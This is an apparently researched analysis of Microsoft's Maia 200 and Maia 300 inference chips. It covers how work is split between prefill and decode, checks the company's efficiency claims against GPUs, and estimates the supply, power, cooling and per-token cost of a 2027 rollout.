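There are several ways to spread a model over chips, and they differ in how much the chips have to communicate. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every table of weights, and the chips combine their partial results within every layer, so even short delays add up. Xu, Heddes and colleagues estimate that a small message takes about 4 microseconds to pass through Maia 200's switches. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer would therefore spend at least 0.64 milliseconds per token on these delays, or 11% of the ideal 5.8-millisecond step. For this reason, Microsoft keeps tensor parallelism inside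 a rack, according to Peddie.

Racks can share a model in other ways. In pipeline parallelism, one group of chips runs the early layers and passes its results to another group that runs the later ones, so data crosses between groups only a few times per token. In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts. Optical switches connect up to 128 racks, or 12,288 accelerators, to let them share models. A single request uses a tiny fraction of these accelerators, but a scheduler can choose from all of them.

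### Separate chips for prefill and decode

If the same chip does both prefill and decode, a long prompt can delay everyone else's replies. The example model has 80 billion weights at 4 bits each, so a 12,000-token transcript needs about 1.9 quadrillion operations, which take at least 0.14 seconds on one Maia 300. Meanwhile, replies to the 32 people already in conversation would pause for the time it normally takes to write 24 tokens. Software can split the prefill into slices and write a few tokens between them, but then the user who sent the transcript waits longer.

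Microsoft instead assigns the two phases to separate workers, each made up of one or more chips that together hold a copy of the model. A prefill worker reads the transcript, builds the key-value state and produces the first token. It then sends the state over the network to a decode worker, which adds the conversation to its batch and generates the remaining tokens.

InfoQ notes that the state travels over one Ethernet-based network, whether it moves within a rack or between racks. Other accelerators often use a different kind of connection for each, and data that moves from one to the other has to pass through the host processor or a separate network card. Deutscher reports that Maia 300 can also shift bandwidth between traffic within racks and traffic across them.

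Maia 200's network speeds give a rough estimate of how long it takes to move the state. Each Maia 200 chip can send 400 GB per second to the switches, so 2 GB of state takes 5 milliseconds. The links between racks have a third of that capacity, so the transfer takes 15 milliseconds if every chip sends data to another rack at once. Both delays are small compared with a first-token target of at least 300 milliseconds. A prefill worker can also overlap much of the transfer with computation by sending each layer's state as soon as it is ready.

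Microsoft can also tune the chips for their role. Xu, Heddes and colleagues explain that Maia 200 has separate clocks for computing and memory. Operators can run both at high speed for prefill and slow the computing clock for decode. Slowing it saves power and reduces speed only a little, because the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle much of the time.

#### Setting the split

Microsoft can size the prefill and decode groups independently. According to Peddie, a service for long documents gives more hardware to prefill, while a chat service gives more to decode. With the example model, peak speeds and decode batches of 32, a Maia 300 needs about 0.012 milliseconds to read a token of the prompt and 0.18 to write one. If a rack handled only one kind of request, its 96 chips would divide like this:

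| Request | Tokens to process | Tokens to write | Prefill chips | Decode chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copilot question | 1,700 | 300 | 26 | 70 |
| Meeting summary | 12,000 | 500 | 58 | 38 |
| Agent call, no stored state | 9,500 | 500 | 53 | 43 |
| Agent call, state kept for 8,000 tokens | 1,500 | 500 | 16 | 80 |

The agent needs more than three times as many prefill chips if the system discards the agent's state between calls. The right share of prefill chips for Cowork therefore depends heavily on how much memory Microsoft is willing to use to store the state of paused tasks.

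In practice, decode would take a larger share in all four splits, because prefill runs closer to the chip's peak speed. Maia 200 reached up to 96% of its peak speed on 8-bit multiplications limited by arithmetic, compared with the 56% of peak bandwidth on those limited by memory.

### Where the design can lose efficiency

A fixed split between prefill and decode chips leaves some idle when the traffic changes. Suppose a rack set up for meeting summaries, with 58 prefill chips and 38 decode chips, receives only Copilot questions. Its decode chips could handle about 700 questions a second, while a rack with the right split could handle 1,300. Three quarters of the prefill chips would be idle. Such swings are likely, since many meetings end on the hour and people ask for the summaries soon afterwards.

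Schedulers can respond by giving chips a different role or, Peddie reports, by using spare capacity in another rack of the same group without changing the kernels. But spare chips are idle too until a scheduler assigns them work, so Microsoft must either pay for unused hardware or make some users wait at busy times.

Congestion is a risk because one network carries both large transfers of state and the small messages that chips exchange in every layer. If a few 2 GB transfers fill a link, a message of a few kilobytes may get stuck behind them, and a whole batch of conversations stops until that message arrives. Maia 200's network reduces this risk by spreading packets over many paths, resending only lost packets and prioritizing urgent traffic.

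Microsoft's engineers describe the demands on the network differently. Dighe and Levin argue for a cheaper network on the grounds that inference needs only moderate coordination between chips, whereas in training all the chips may exchange data at once. But Xu, Heddes and colleagues write that mixture-of-experts models often need this all-to-all exchange, at extremely high bandwidth. If many tokens are routed to the same expert, the chips that hold it also become a bottleneck while others wait. A network that works well for one model may therefore slow down another.

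Models that lose accuracy at 4 bits need higher precision, which makes the chip much slower. If the example model needed 16 bits per weight, its weights would grow from 40 to 160 GB and the decode step would take 12.4 milliseconds, a little over twice as long. Prefill would slow down more. If Maia 300 loses as much speed at 16 bits as Maia 200 does, prefill for the 12,000-token transcript would take at least 1.1 seconds instead of 0.14, so services for long documents would slow down the most.

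Maia 300 can also store numbers in fewer than 3 bits and convert them to a wider format in hardware before the arithmetic. Borkar and Dighe write that narrower formats allow for "larger models, longer contexts, and more concurrent sessions within the same power envelope". At 2.5 bits per weight, the example model's weights would take up 25 GB and the decode step would take 4.9 milliseconds, provided the answers were still good enough. Halving the key-value state instead would save more, cutting the step to 4.0 milliseconds, because the state for the 32 conversations takes up 64 of the 104 GB.

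## What the efficiency figures show

In October 2026, Microsoft made four comparisons of how much work Maia systems get done. Two compare Maia 300 with Maia 200, and two compare a Maia chip with GPUs.

| Microsoft's system | Compared with | Stated advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Full Maia 300 rack | Maia 200 rack | Up to 7 times the tokens |
| Full Maia 300 rack | Maia 200 rack | More than 2.5 times the performance per watt |
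| Maia 300 | "Leading GPU-based systems" | 40% more tokens per megawatt |
| Maia 200, on AI features in Teams and Copilot | "Leading GPU-based systems" | Up to 1.7 times the output per watt |

Tokens per megawatt is the number of tokens a system produces each second, divided by the power it draws in megawatts. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned Microsoft's claim on this measure. The claim is open to question because the result depends on the GPUs, model and response speed Microsoft chose, and Reuters notes that Microsoft did not name the GPU systems.

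Only the last comparison concerns a chip already in service. Deutscher writes that Microsoft "estimates" the 40% and "expects" the sevenfold increase, so both figures are forecasts for a chip due in 2027.

In January, Guthrie had claimed that Maia 200 gave 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware in Microsoft's fleet and three times the 4-bit performance of Amazon's Trainium3 chip. The 4-bit figure measures peak arithmetic, which matters little for decode. Maia 200 has only 43% more memory bandwidth than Trainium3, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft introduces newest in-house AI chip*.

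### Maia 300 against Maia 200

The two comparisons of Maia 300 with Maia 200, seven times the tokens per rack and 2.5 times the work per watt, are consistent with each other. Together they imply that a Maia 300 rack draws 2.8 times as much power as a Maia 200 rack. A Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts, so a Maia 200 rack would draw about 60. Its 48 chips, at 750 watts each, would use 36 kilowatts, leaving a plausible 24 kilowatts for everything else. Because a Maia 300 rack holds twice as many chips, Peddie calculates that each chip produces about 3.5 times as many tokens.

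The source of the factor of 3.5 is less obvious, because no main specification of the chip improved that much. Peak 4-bit arithmetic rose by 36% and memory bandwidth by a factor of 2.6. Peddie points out that the whole rack has five times the bandwidth of its predecessor, which accounts for much, but not all, of a sevenfold gain. Better kernels or a better network could account for the rest, as could requiring a minimum response speed, even with no other improvement.

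The example model from the decode calculation has 40 GB of weights and 2 GB of key-value state per conversation. If every user must get a new token at least every 15 milliseconds, Maia 200 can read 105 GB in that time. The weights take up 40 GB, which leaves 65 GB, enough for 32 conversations. Maia 300 can read 270 GB, which leaves 230 GB, enough for 115 conversations. It therefore serves about 3.6 times as many users, because both chips have to read the same weights and the faster one has much more time left over.

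The gain depends on the speed that Microsoft requires:

| Longest wait for each token | Tokens per second, Maia 200 | Tokens per second, Maia 300 | Gain per chip |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 ms | 170 | 5,700 | 34 times |
| 8 ms | 1,000 | 6,500 | 6.5 times |
| 15 ms | 2,150 | 7,700 | 3.6 times |
| 30 ms | 2,800 | 7,750 | 2.7 times |

These are upper limits at peak bandwidth, and an operator who needed a token every 6 milliseconds would split the model over several chips instead. But an ordinary speed requirement is enough to produce a 3.5-fold gain, so the sevenfold claim is believable for work that is mainly decode.

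Prefill should gain far less. A Maia 300 rack has twice as many chips as a Maia 200 rack, and each chip can do 36% more arithmetic, so the rack could process at most about 2.7 times as many prompt tokens. If it drew 2.8 times the power, its efficiency would not improve. Meeting summaries use long transcripts and produce short outputs, so they may fall well short of the 2.5-fold gain per watt.

### The two GPU comparisons

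The two GPU comparisons cannot have used the same GPUs under the same conditions. If Maia 200 does 1.7 times as much work per watt as the GPUs, and Maia 300 does 2.5 times as much as Maia 200, then Maia 300 should do 4.25 times as much as the GPUs. Microsoft puts the figure at 1.4. If that figure applied to the same GPUs and conditions, Maia 200 would do only 56% as much work per watt as the GPUs, and Microsoft would be running part of Copilot on chips that need about 80% more electricity than the GPUs for the same work.

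If the GPUs in the Maia 300 comparison were newer and about three times as efficient as those in the Maia 200 comparison, that would explain the gap. Different workloads could also explain it. The 1.7 figure is a best case, and it covers features for which Maia 200 is probably well suited. *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026), a paper from the analyst firm Signal65, describes how Microsoft can use Maia where the software and workload suit it and keep Nvidia's and AMD's chips for other jobs. A comparison limited to work that Microsoft picked for Maia will tend to overstate Maia's advantage. The 40% figure may cover a wider range of work.

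#### Which GPUs?

Deutscher thinks "leading GPU-based systems" probably means Nvidia's, and chip specifications suggest that the B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems, is a plausible candidate. The B300 reads 8 terabytes per second from memory and has a power rating of 1,400 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. Maia 200 reads 7 terabytes per second at 750 watts, so it has 1.6 times as much bandwidth per watt, which is close to Microsoft's figure of 1.7. Microsoft also had the hardware to make the comparison, because it had deployed what it called the first large-scale GB300 cluster, according to TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026).

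Reuters compares a Maia 300 rack, which uses 167 kilowatts for 96 chips, with a GB300 rack, which uses 142 kilowatts for 72 GPUs. That is 1.74 kilowatts per Maia chip and 1.97 per GPU, or 12% less for Maia. Efficiency also depends on how many tokens each chip produces, so this doesn't show that Maia is 12% more efficient. A chip that used half the electricity but produced a quarter of the tokens would use twice as much electricity per token.

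Memory bandwidth is a rough proxy for output when most of the work is decode. A Maia 300 rack has about 10.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth per kilowatt, compared with about 4.1 for a GB300 rack. By this measure, Maia's advantage would be 2.5-fold, much more than Microsoft claims. Either the GPUs use their bandwidth far better than Maia does, or Microsoft was comparing Maia with a newer system than the GB300.

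The obvious candidate is Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the Blackwell generation that includes the GB300. If Maia 300 has 20% less bandwidth than a Rubin GPU, as Deutscher reports, the GPU reads about 22.5 terabytes per second. Maia 300 would then have 40% more bandwidth per watt if a Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs drew about 220 kilowatts, but only 15% more if the rack drew 180. Vera Rubin therefore fits the 40% figure better than the GB300 does, though this is weak evidence because bandwidth doesn't account for prefill, software or the network.

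### Nvidia's own multiples

It matters which GPUs Microsoft used for its comparison, because Nvidia claims a large gain from one generation to the next. Nvidia says Vera Rubin has up to ten times Blackwell's inference throughput per megawatt on Kimi K2, an open Chinese model. If Microsoft compared Maia 300 with Vera Rubin, Maia 300 would be 40% more efficient. But if it used Blackwell, and Copilot saw the same tenfold gain, Vera Rubin would be about seven times as efficient as Maia 300.

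Like Microsoft's figure, the tenfold figure does not apply universally. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*, an article on the company's claims about AI agents, gives Vera Rubin up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on agentic work. This figure is higher even though the GB300 is the improved version of Blackwell, so the workload evidently matters more than the difference between the two Blackwell versions.

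Nvidia's comparisons between the GB300 and Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, vary even more. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives up to 25 times the performance per watt on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Elsewhere Nvidia gives up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt for work that needs quick responses. TechBriefly also reports a 50-fold gain, in "AI factory output", but that figure multiplies a tenfold gain in tokens per second for each user by a fivefold gain in tokens per second per megawatt. With those gains, a data centre with a fixed power supply would produce five times as much text, and each user would receive it ten times faster.

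The table of Maia speeds partly explains such large multiples. At 30 milliseconds per token, Maia 300 produces 2.7 times as much as Maia 200. At 6 milliseconds, the multiple rises to 34, mostly because Maia 200 is so close to missing that speed that it can handle only one conversation. A supplier can get an impressive multiple by choosing a speed that its older product barely reaches.

### What else moves the number

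Microsoft says interactive copilots need quick responses, bulk summarisation needs high output at a given cost, and advanced reasoning needs sustained performance over long contexts and many steps. No single tokens-per-megawatt figure can describe all three workloads, even on one chip.

With the example model, one megawatt could power about 575 Maia 300 chips, including their share of the rack. Increasing the batch size from one conversation per chip to as many as fit in memory would raise their maximum combined output from 250,000 to 4.5 million tokens per second, a factor of 18.

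Long conversations lower throughput per megawatt again. If each conversation had 12 GB of state instead of 2, as an agent's might after many steps, a chip would have room for 20 conversations. A megawatt would then yield about 740,000 tokens per second, a sixth of the maximum with shorter conversations. Cowork could therefore produce far fewer tokens per megawatt than Copilot's chat on the same racks.

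The choice of model affects the comparison between chips as well as the absolute figures. A model whose weights fill most of a chip's memory leaves little room for batches, which is a bigger problem for a chip with less memory. The number format also affects the comparison. If Microsoft ran a model at 4 bits on Maia and at 8 bits on the GPUs, some of Maia's advantage would come from the format, and the GPUs could also gain from running at 4 bits if the answers stayed good enough.

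Figures per megawatt also depend on where the power is measured. A data centre's electricity meter counts cooling and other losses that a measurement at the rack leaves out. Engineers express this overhead as the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. Nvidia gives this ratio as 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin, so of every megawatt the building draws, 800 kilowatts reach the computers with Blackwell and 909 with Vera Rubin.

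That is large enough to matter for a 40% advantage. If Microsoft measured the 40% at the rack, then put the Maia racks in a building with a ratio of 1.25 while the GPUs ran in one with 1.1, Maia's advantage at the building's meter would shrink to 23%. This is plausible because The Straits Times reports that Maia 300 can also run in older, air-cooled data centres, where cooling may take more power.

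### Public benchmarks and a fair test

Public benchmarks exist for this sort of comparison. Nvidia's *Resolving data center thermal constraints maximizing compute output* cites three to support its claims: MLPerf, the Artificial Analysis System Load Test and InferenceX, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. MLPerf, the oldest, sets the model, the accuracy and the response times, and companies can submit power measurements along with their speeds.

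It is unconfirmed whether Maia has appeared in any of the three. Reuters, The Straits Times and Deutscher attribute their efficiency figures for Maia to Microsoft. Outside testers cannot buy the chip to check the figures, and Tom's Hardware calls a direct comparison of Maia 200 with Nvidia's GPU "a fool's errand". Xu, Heddes and colleagues tested matrix multiplication on Maia 200, but their tests do not give tokens per megawatt for a complete model.

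To test the 40% figure fairly, engineers would run the same model on a Maia 300 rack and a full Vera Rubin rack, and check that both give equally accurate answers before comparing efficiency. Each company should tune the kernels for its own system. Nvidia's post on performance per watt reports better results when 72 GPUs work as one group than when 8 do, so a comparison with eight-GPU servers would favour Maia.

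The testers would then send both racks the same mix of requests, with real prompt and reply lengths, and set limits on waiting time. They might require that 99% of users get the first token within a second and each later one within 25 milliseconds. They would add users until each rack missed a limit, and record the tokens written and the electricity used by everything in the rack, including prefill chips, host processors and the network. They would need to measure cooling outside the rack separately.

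Repeating the test with stricter and looser limits would produce a curve of output against speed. Nvidia publishes such curves for individual models, arguing that "any single number only tells part of the story". Maia 300 might lead by 40% at 25 milliseconds per token but trail at 5. It would then suit Copilot's chat better than an agent that must write thousands of tokens to finish a task. Microsoft could publish the same curve for Maia 200 before 2027, since it already has the chips, the GPUs and the Copilot traffic in its own data centres.

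## What the rollout from 2027 requires

Microsoft can deploy Maia 300 chips only as fast as its suppliers can make them and its data centres can power and cool them. Reuters reported that the company might install more than a million of them in 2027, which would take more than 10,000 racks, eight million stacks of memory and nearly the output of two nuclear reactors.

### A million chips in racks and gigawatts

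Each rack holds 96 chips and draws up to 167 kilowatts, so a million chips would fill about 10,400 racks and draw up to 1.74 gigawatts. At that maximum, one gigawatt is enough for about 6,000 racks, or 575,000 chips.

These figures exclude cooling and the building's other loads. The last column adds 10 to 25% for them, the range Nvidia gives for its own systems.

| Maia 300 chips | Racks | Power at the racks | Power for the whole building |
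|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300,000 | 3,125 | 0.52 GW | 0.57–0.65 GW |
| 575,000 | 5,990 | 1.00 GW | 1.10–1.25 GW |
| 1,000,000 | 10,417 | 1.74 GW | 1.91–2.17 GW |
| 1,150,000 | 11,979 | 2.00 GW | 2.20–2.50 GW |
| 1,725,000 | 17,969 | 3.00 GW | 3.30–3.75 GW |

"Multi-gigawatt" ought to mean at least two gigawatts. A million chips would draw less than that at the racks, though the total could exceed two gigawatts at the building's electricity meter. Microsoft would need 1.15 million chips to reach two gigawatts at the racks and 1.725 million to reach three. The company hasn't said how many gigawatts it means, where it measures them or by what year it wants them.

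Maia 200 adds little to the total. Microsoft had made only tens of thousands of the chips by August, according to the Taiwanese business news report *微軟自研AI晶片Maia 300擴產 傳台積電奪逾30萬顆大單* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). At roughly 1.25 kilowatts each, including their share of the rack, 50,000 would draw about 60 megawatts. So even if Microsoft counts the whole Maia family, nearly all of the gigawatts must come from Maia 300 unless it orders far more of the older chip.

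The figure of a million chips is recent. In August, Reuters' *Microsoft plans to unveil next-generation AI chip in September, The Information reports* (2026) described talks between Microsoft and TSMC about capacity for more than 300,000 chips in 2027, or about half a gigawatt. Microsoft's eventual aim was more than a million, with no date given, and The Information's sources warned that component supplies and the talks with TSMC could limit that number. Andrew Wall of Azure Maia replied that the reported figures "don't reflect the scale of our program". Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026) also mentions a Microsoft manager's aim of producing gigawatts' worth of Maia chips, again without a date.

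Two months later, the million was a possible total for 2027. Microsoft may have secured much more capacity by then, or the August figure may have been too low. Microsoft may also still have been negotiating, which would explain why it said "potentially".

Some of the supply could also go to other companies. Reuters reported in August that Microsoft wanted to persuade large cloud customers such as Anthropic to adopt Maia 300. The October figure of a million chips was for Microsoft's internal services, so any chips for Anthropic would have to be added to that total or reduce the number available for Copilot.

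The first million Maia chips may not be enough to keep running most of the work for long, because demand is growing so fast. According to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's October results, Copilot's daily users rose by almost 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft combined chat, Cowork and other tools into one Copilot product in the same quarter, which may have raised the count. If Maia handled half of Copilot's work at the start of such a year and Microsoft added no more Maia chips, Maia's share would fall to about a tenth by the end, assuming the work per user stayed the same. Cheaper models could reduce the work per user, but agents will probably increase it.

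### Making the silicon

TSMC is the only confirmed supplier of Maia 300's silicon. Each chip needs both the 2-nanometre computing chiplets and the 3-nanometre supporting dies, so a shortage of either would delay production.

Chang (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts*, describes Microsoft as an early adopter of the 2-nanometre process. Early adopters get more efficient transistors sooner, but factories usually lose more dies to defects in a process's first years. Microsoft limits these losses by using chiplets, since a defect in a small die wastes less silicon than one in a large die.

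A million chips need four million working computing chiplets. Suppose each chiplet measures 300 square millimetres, so that a standard wafer has room for about 200. TSMC then has to process about 29,000 wafers if 70% of the chiplets work, or about 25,000 if 80% do. An advanced wafer typically spends around four months in the factory, so TSMC can't quickly make up for a bad batch.

The Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網 names three other companies that might benefit. It says that Marvell, an American chip designer, works with Microsoft on custom chips, and it suggests watching for new orders at ASE and KYEC, two Taiwanese companies that package and test chips. This is a forecast for investors and doesn't confirm that any of the three has a contract for Maia 300. The article also expected the large order to go to TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, but the computing chiplets use the newer process.

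### Memory and packaging

Each Maia 300 has eight 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, so a million chips need eight million stacks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, but it is unconfirmed which of them will supply Maia 300.

Microsoft will compete with Nvidia for this memory, because each Rubin accelerator also carries 288 gigabytes of HBM4. However, Maia 300's bandwidth works out at 2.25 terabytes per second per stack, while a Rubin with eight stacks would need about 2.8. Microsoft may therefore be able to use stacks that are too slow for Nvidia, and slower stacks are usually easier to make.

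Memory prices are already a problem. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that capital spending in the September quarter included higher memory and storage costs, 陆 reports. Memory makers commonly sell HBM many months in advance, so it is hard for a buyer to triple an order during the year.

The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the separate dies so closely that they can work as one chip. Deutscher lists fifteen parts for Maia 300: four computing chiplets, eight memory stacks, one chiplet that controls the device and two that move data in and out. Ordinary circuit boards can't fit enough wires between a processor and its memory stacks. TSMC's CoWoS packaging method solves this by placing the dies on a layer with extremely fine wiring.

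James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, wrote in June that TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines were sold out through 2027. Microsoft may have already booked some of that capacity for Maia 300. But going from 300,000 chips to a million would require packaging 700,000 more. Unless Microsoft reserved capacity for them before June, it would have to wait for TSMC to expand or for another customer to give up its place.

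James calls Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, the only credible second source. EMIB connects neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges instead of one large layer underneath them all. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million of its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2028. However, Chang reports that too few packages made with EMIB-T, a newer version, come out working, and also mentions delays to Google's next TPU.

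Intel therefore looks unlikely to be much help in 2027. Maia 300's packaging method is unconfirmed, but if Microsoft designed the chip for CoWoS, switching to EMIB would require a new package design and another round of tests. Packaging yield also matters a great deal for a chip with this many parts, because a failure at that step can waste good computing dies and eight expensive memory stacks.

### From prototype to volume production

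Maia 300 was probably still a prototype in October, judging by the picture in Borkar and Dighe's post. Engineers use a prototype, which is a working sample, to find faults. They check that its circuits give correct results, its memory runs at full speed and the chip stays within its power and heat limits. In 2023 Microsoft described a laboratory on its Redmond campus that runs such tests on chips in several steps.

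Some of the work can start before Maia 300 arrives. Guthrie says Microsoft tested much of the Maia 200 system, including the network and cooling equipment, before it had the chip. The same approach would let engineers write and check many of Maia 300's kernels on a simulator, but they would need real hardware to confirm speed, power use and reliability.

According to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026), "production deployments" of Maia 300 should begin in 2027. The phrase refers to systems that serve real users, not to the start of volume manufacturing. It is unconfirmed whether TSMC had begun making the chip in volume by early December.

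Having a million chips in service by the end of 2027 would require an early start. Suppose making a wafer takes four months, packaging and testing the chips takes two, and building, transporting and installing the racks takes another two. TSMC would then have to start the last wafers by the end of April. If volume production began in November 2026, TSMC would have six months and would need to start enough wafers each month for about 167,000 chips. A January start would leave four months and raise that number to 250,000.

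A slower start might still meet the broader promise to begin multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027. TSMC could start wafers throughout 2027, and Microsoft would install many of the chips in 2028.

### Building and starting the racks

No rack assembler for Maia 300 is confirmed. At four accelerators per tray, assembling a million accelerators into racks would take 250,000 trays and 250,000 host processors. Peddie reports that every rack also has three liquid-cooled trays for its six switch chips, so the million accelerators would also need about 31,000 switch trays and 62,500 switch chips. If any of these parts is late, it could delay a rack even when all 96 of its accelerators are ready.

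Delivering 10,400 racks evenly over a year means delivering 200 a week. If the first racks arrived in July, the assembler would have to deliver 400 a week to finish by the end of the year. Before shipping a rack, the assembler would normally check the cooling pipes for leaks and run the hardware under load for some time, because weak parts often fail early.

At the data centre, technicians connect each rack to power, cooling and the network. A full group of 128 racks draws about 21 megawatts, and a million chips would make up just over 81 groups. Microsoft can use a group before it is complete, because a model that fits within one rack can start serving requests while technicians install the others.

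A network link of 100 gigabits per second can copy a 500-gigabyte model with a trillion parameters in 40 seconds. Preparing the kernels and checking the model's answers takes longer, but Microsoft can do most of that work while TSMC makes the chips. Operators would then normally send a small share of requests to the new racks and increase it as they gain confidence.

### Power and space

Microsoft added 24 data centres in the September quarter, according to 陆. That count doesn't show how much power they can supply, which varies widely between buildings. At that rate, Microsoft would open 96 in 2027. Spread across those 96, a million Maia 300 chips would need an average of about 20 megawatts in each, even with efficient cooling, and the buildings would also have to hold GPUs, ordinary servers and storage.

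Carroll, the editor of the trade publication Converge! Network Digest, reported in April that the data-centre company Nscale would provide Microsoft with more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs at a 230-megawatt campus in Norway. The load from the million Maia chips would fill eight or nine campuses of that size.

New grid connections can take years, so most of the power for 2027 must come from sites Microsoft had already built or started by late 2026. A utility has to supply a substation, transformers and sometimes new lines before a finished building can run its racks. Microsoft can give Maia space it had intended for GPUs, so a power shortage would threaten the Maia rollout less than the company's total AI capacity.

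A lack of money is less likely to delay the work. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the September quarter, less than its forecast of more than $50 billion. The gap could come from late deliveries or the timing of payments, but it doesn't suggest that Microsoft has run out of money for chips.

Microsoft has not confirmed where the first Maia 300 racks will go. The data centres that already run Maia 200 would be sensible places to start because their staff know how to operate Maia systems, but these sites may not have enough spare power for the much larger rollout.

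### Liquid cooling in older buildings

A Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts of power and gives off the same amount of heat. An older air-cooled room often allows around 10 kilowatts per rack, so one Maia rack can need as much cooling as about 17 conventional ones.

Liquid carries away at least 134 kilowatts of this heat. It flows through metal plates pressed against the hottest chips, while fans cool the memory and storage in the trays. Water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius can carry away 134 kilowatts at a flow of about 3.2 litres per second. Air warming by the same amount would have to flow through a single cabinet at about 11,000 litres per second.

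Peddie describes two ways to remove heat from the racks. In a building with suitable pipes, operators can use the facility's water supply. In an air-cooled building, they can add a heat-exchanger unit that circulates liquid through the rack in a closed loop, cools it with a radiator and fans, and releases the heat into the room. Guthrie says Microsoft tested the second generation of this unit for Maia 200, so the method should be fairly familiar to its engineers by 2027.

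The heat-exchanger unit avoids bringing water pipes into the room, but the building's air conditioning still has to remove all the heat. An older data centre with 10 megawatts of electricity and cooling for its computers could run about 60 racks, or 5,750 chips, regardless of its floor space. The unit's fans also use some power, which slightly lowers that number. Operators would also have to remove the old servers first, and perhaps strengthen the floor and upgrade the power cables.

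Old buildings can therefore help Microsoft start quickly, but they are an awkward way to reach several gigawatts. If each held 60 racks, Microsoft would need more than 170 of them to house a million chips. Few would have room for a full group of 128 racks, so they would suit models that run within one rack or a few. Most of the large rollout probably needs new sites with liquid cooling built in.

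### The most damaging delays

Packaging is the step most likely to keep Microsoft below a million chips in 2027, because packaging lines are reportedly full and the main alternative is reportedly having trouble. A memory shortage is almost as likely to do so. Either shortage would reduce the number of chips without stopping the rollout. If suppliers could package only 600,000 of the million chips, Microsoft could still fill racks that draw about one gigawatt.

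A serious fault in the computing chiplets is less likely but would cause a longer delay. Engineers might need two months to find and correct it, and TSMC another four to make new wafers. If the fault affected only the upper layers of wiring, TSMC could save some of that time by finishing wafers it had held back partway through production. Otherwise, a rollout due to start in July 2027 would slip to January 2028. The previous Maia chip was also delayed by six months, so a slip of this length is realistic, whatever the cause.

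Even a short delay would greatly reduce the number of chips Microsoft could install in 2027, because so much of the work would fall late in the year. If it planned to install a million chips at an even pace from July to December, a three-month delay would leave it with 500,000 by the end of the year, or 0.87 gigawatts.

Microsoft could cover part of the gap by ordering more Maia 200 chips, which already run Copilot and don't depend on the 2-nanometre process. But by Microsoft's figures, a Maia 300 produces about 3.5 times as many tokens. Replacing 100,000 Maia 300s would therefore take about 350,000 Maia 200s, which would draw about 440 megawatts instead of 174. Maia 200 also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so ordering more would help far more with a faulty Maia 300 chiplet than with a packaging shortage.

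GPUs are the more practical substitute if Microsoft is short of many Maia chips. Microsoft already runs Copilot on GPUs, and Carroll reported in March that the company had started up its first Vera Rubin system. A GB300 rack draws 142 kilowatts, less than a Maia 300 rack, so a site with enough power for Maia could take GPUs instead if the cooling and network connections fit. Microsoft would have to secure those GPUs months ahead, before it knew whether Maia 300 would be late. If Maia 300 arrived on time, Microsoft could use the extra GPUs for training or rent them to Azure customers.

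## How Maia could lower the cost of serving AI

Microsoft presents Maia as a way to get more AI for its money and electricity. Rani Borkar, the president of Azure hardware systems and infrastructure, told Reuters that Maia 300 delivers "more intelligence for every watt, every dollar, and every byte of memory". Reuters named cost as a motive in its headline, which ends "with an eye on saving costs". Nadella said in October that the company was focused on cutting the cost of running AI, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy*.

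None of these statements includes a dollar amount, and no price for a Maia 300 is confirmed. The dollar amounts in the worked examples below are therefore assumptions, chosen to show which parts of the cost matter most.

### What a token costs

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of running a system divided by the number of tokens it produces in that hour:

Cost per token = (hardware + electricity + building, per hour) ÷ tokens per hour

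Suppose an accelerator and its share of the rack cost $40,000 and last five years, or 43,800 hours. The hardware then costs about $0.91 an hour. If it draws 1.74 kilowatts, as in a full Maia 300 rack, and cooling and other overhead add 20%, electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour costs about $0.17 an hour. The total is about $1.08 an hour, and hardware makes up about 85% of it.

If Maia 300 produces 40% more tokens per megawatt than GPUs, as Microsoft claims, it uses about 29% less electricity per token. In this example, that lowers the total cost by less than 5%, while halving the price of the hardware lowers it by about 42%.

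Tokens per megawatt can rise in two ways, though, with very different effects on cost. A chip may produce the same number of tokens with less power, which saves only electricity. Or it may produce 40% more tokens with the same power, which also cuts the hardware cost per token by 29% if the chip costs the same to buy. Microsoft's figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

The building adds less to the hourly cost than the hardware does. At an assumed $12 million per megawatt, the accelerator's share of the building costs about $25,000, or $0.11 an hour over 25 years. Microsoft (2026) announced on its July earnings call that it would spread its data centre costs over 25 years instead of 15. Over 15 years, the same share would cost $0.19 an hour. The change saves no cash because it affects only when the cost appears in the accounts. With the building included, the total is $1.19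 an hour, and halving the hardware price would cut that by 38%.

The life of the hardware matters more. A $40,000 system costs $1.14 an hour if it lasts four years and $0.76 if it lasts six. An analyst on Microsoft's January call referred to a six-year depreciation period for hardware, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Andrew Wall of Azure Maia expects Maia 200 to stay useful for four or five years. Going from five years to six would save $0.15 an hour, nearly as much as the electricity bill.

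#### Busy chips and idle chips

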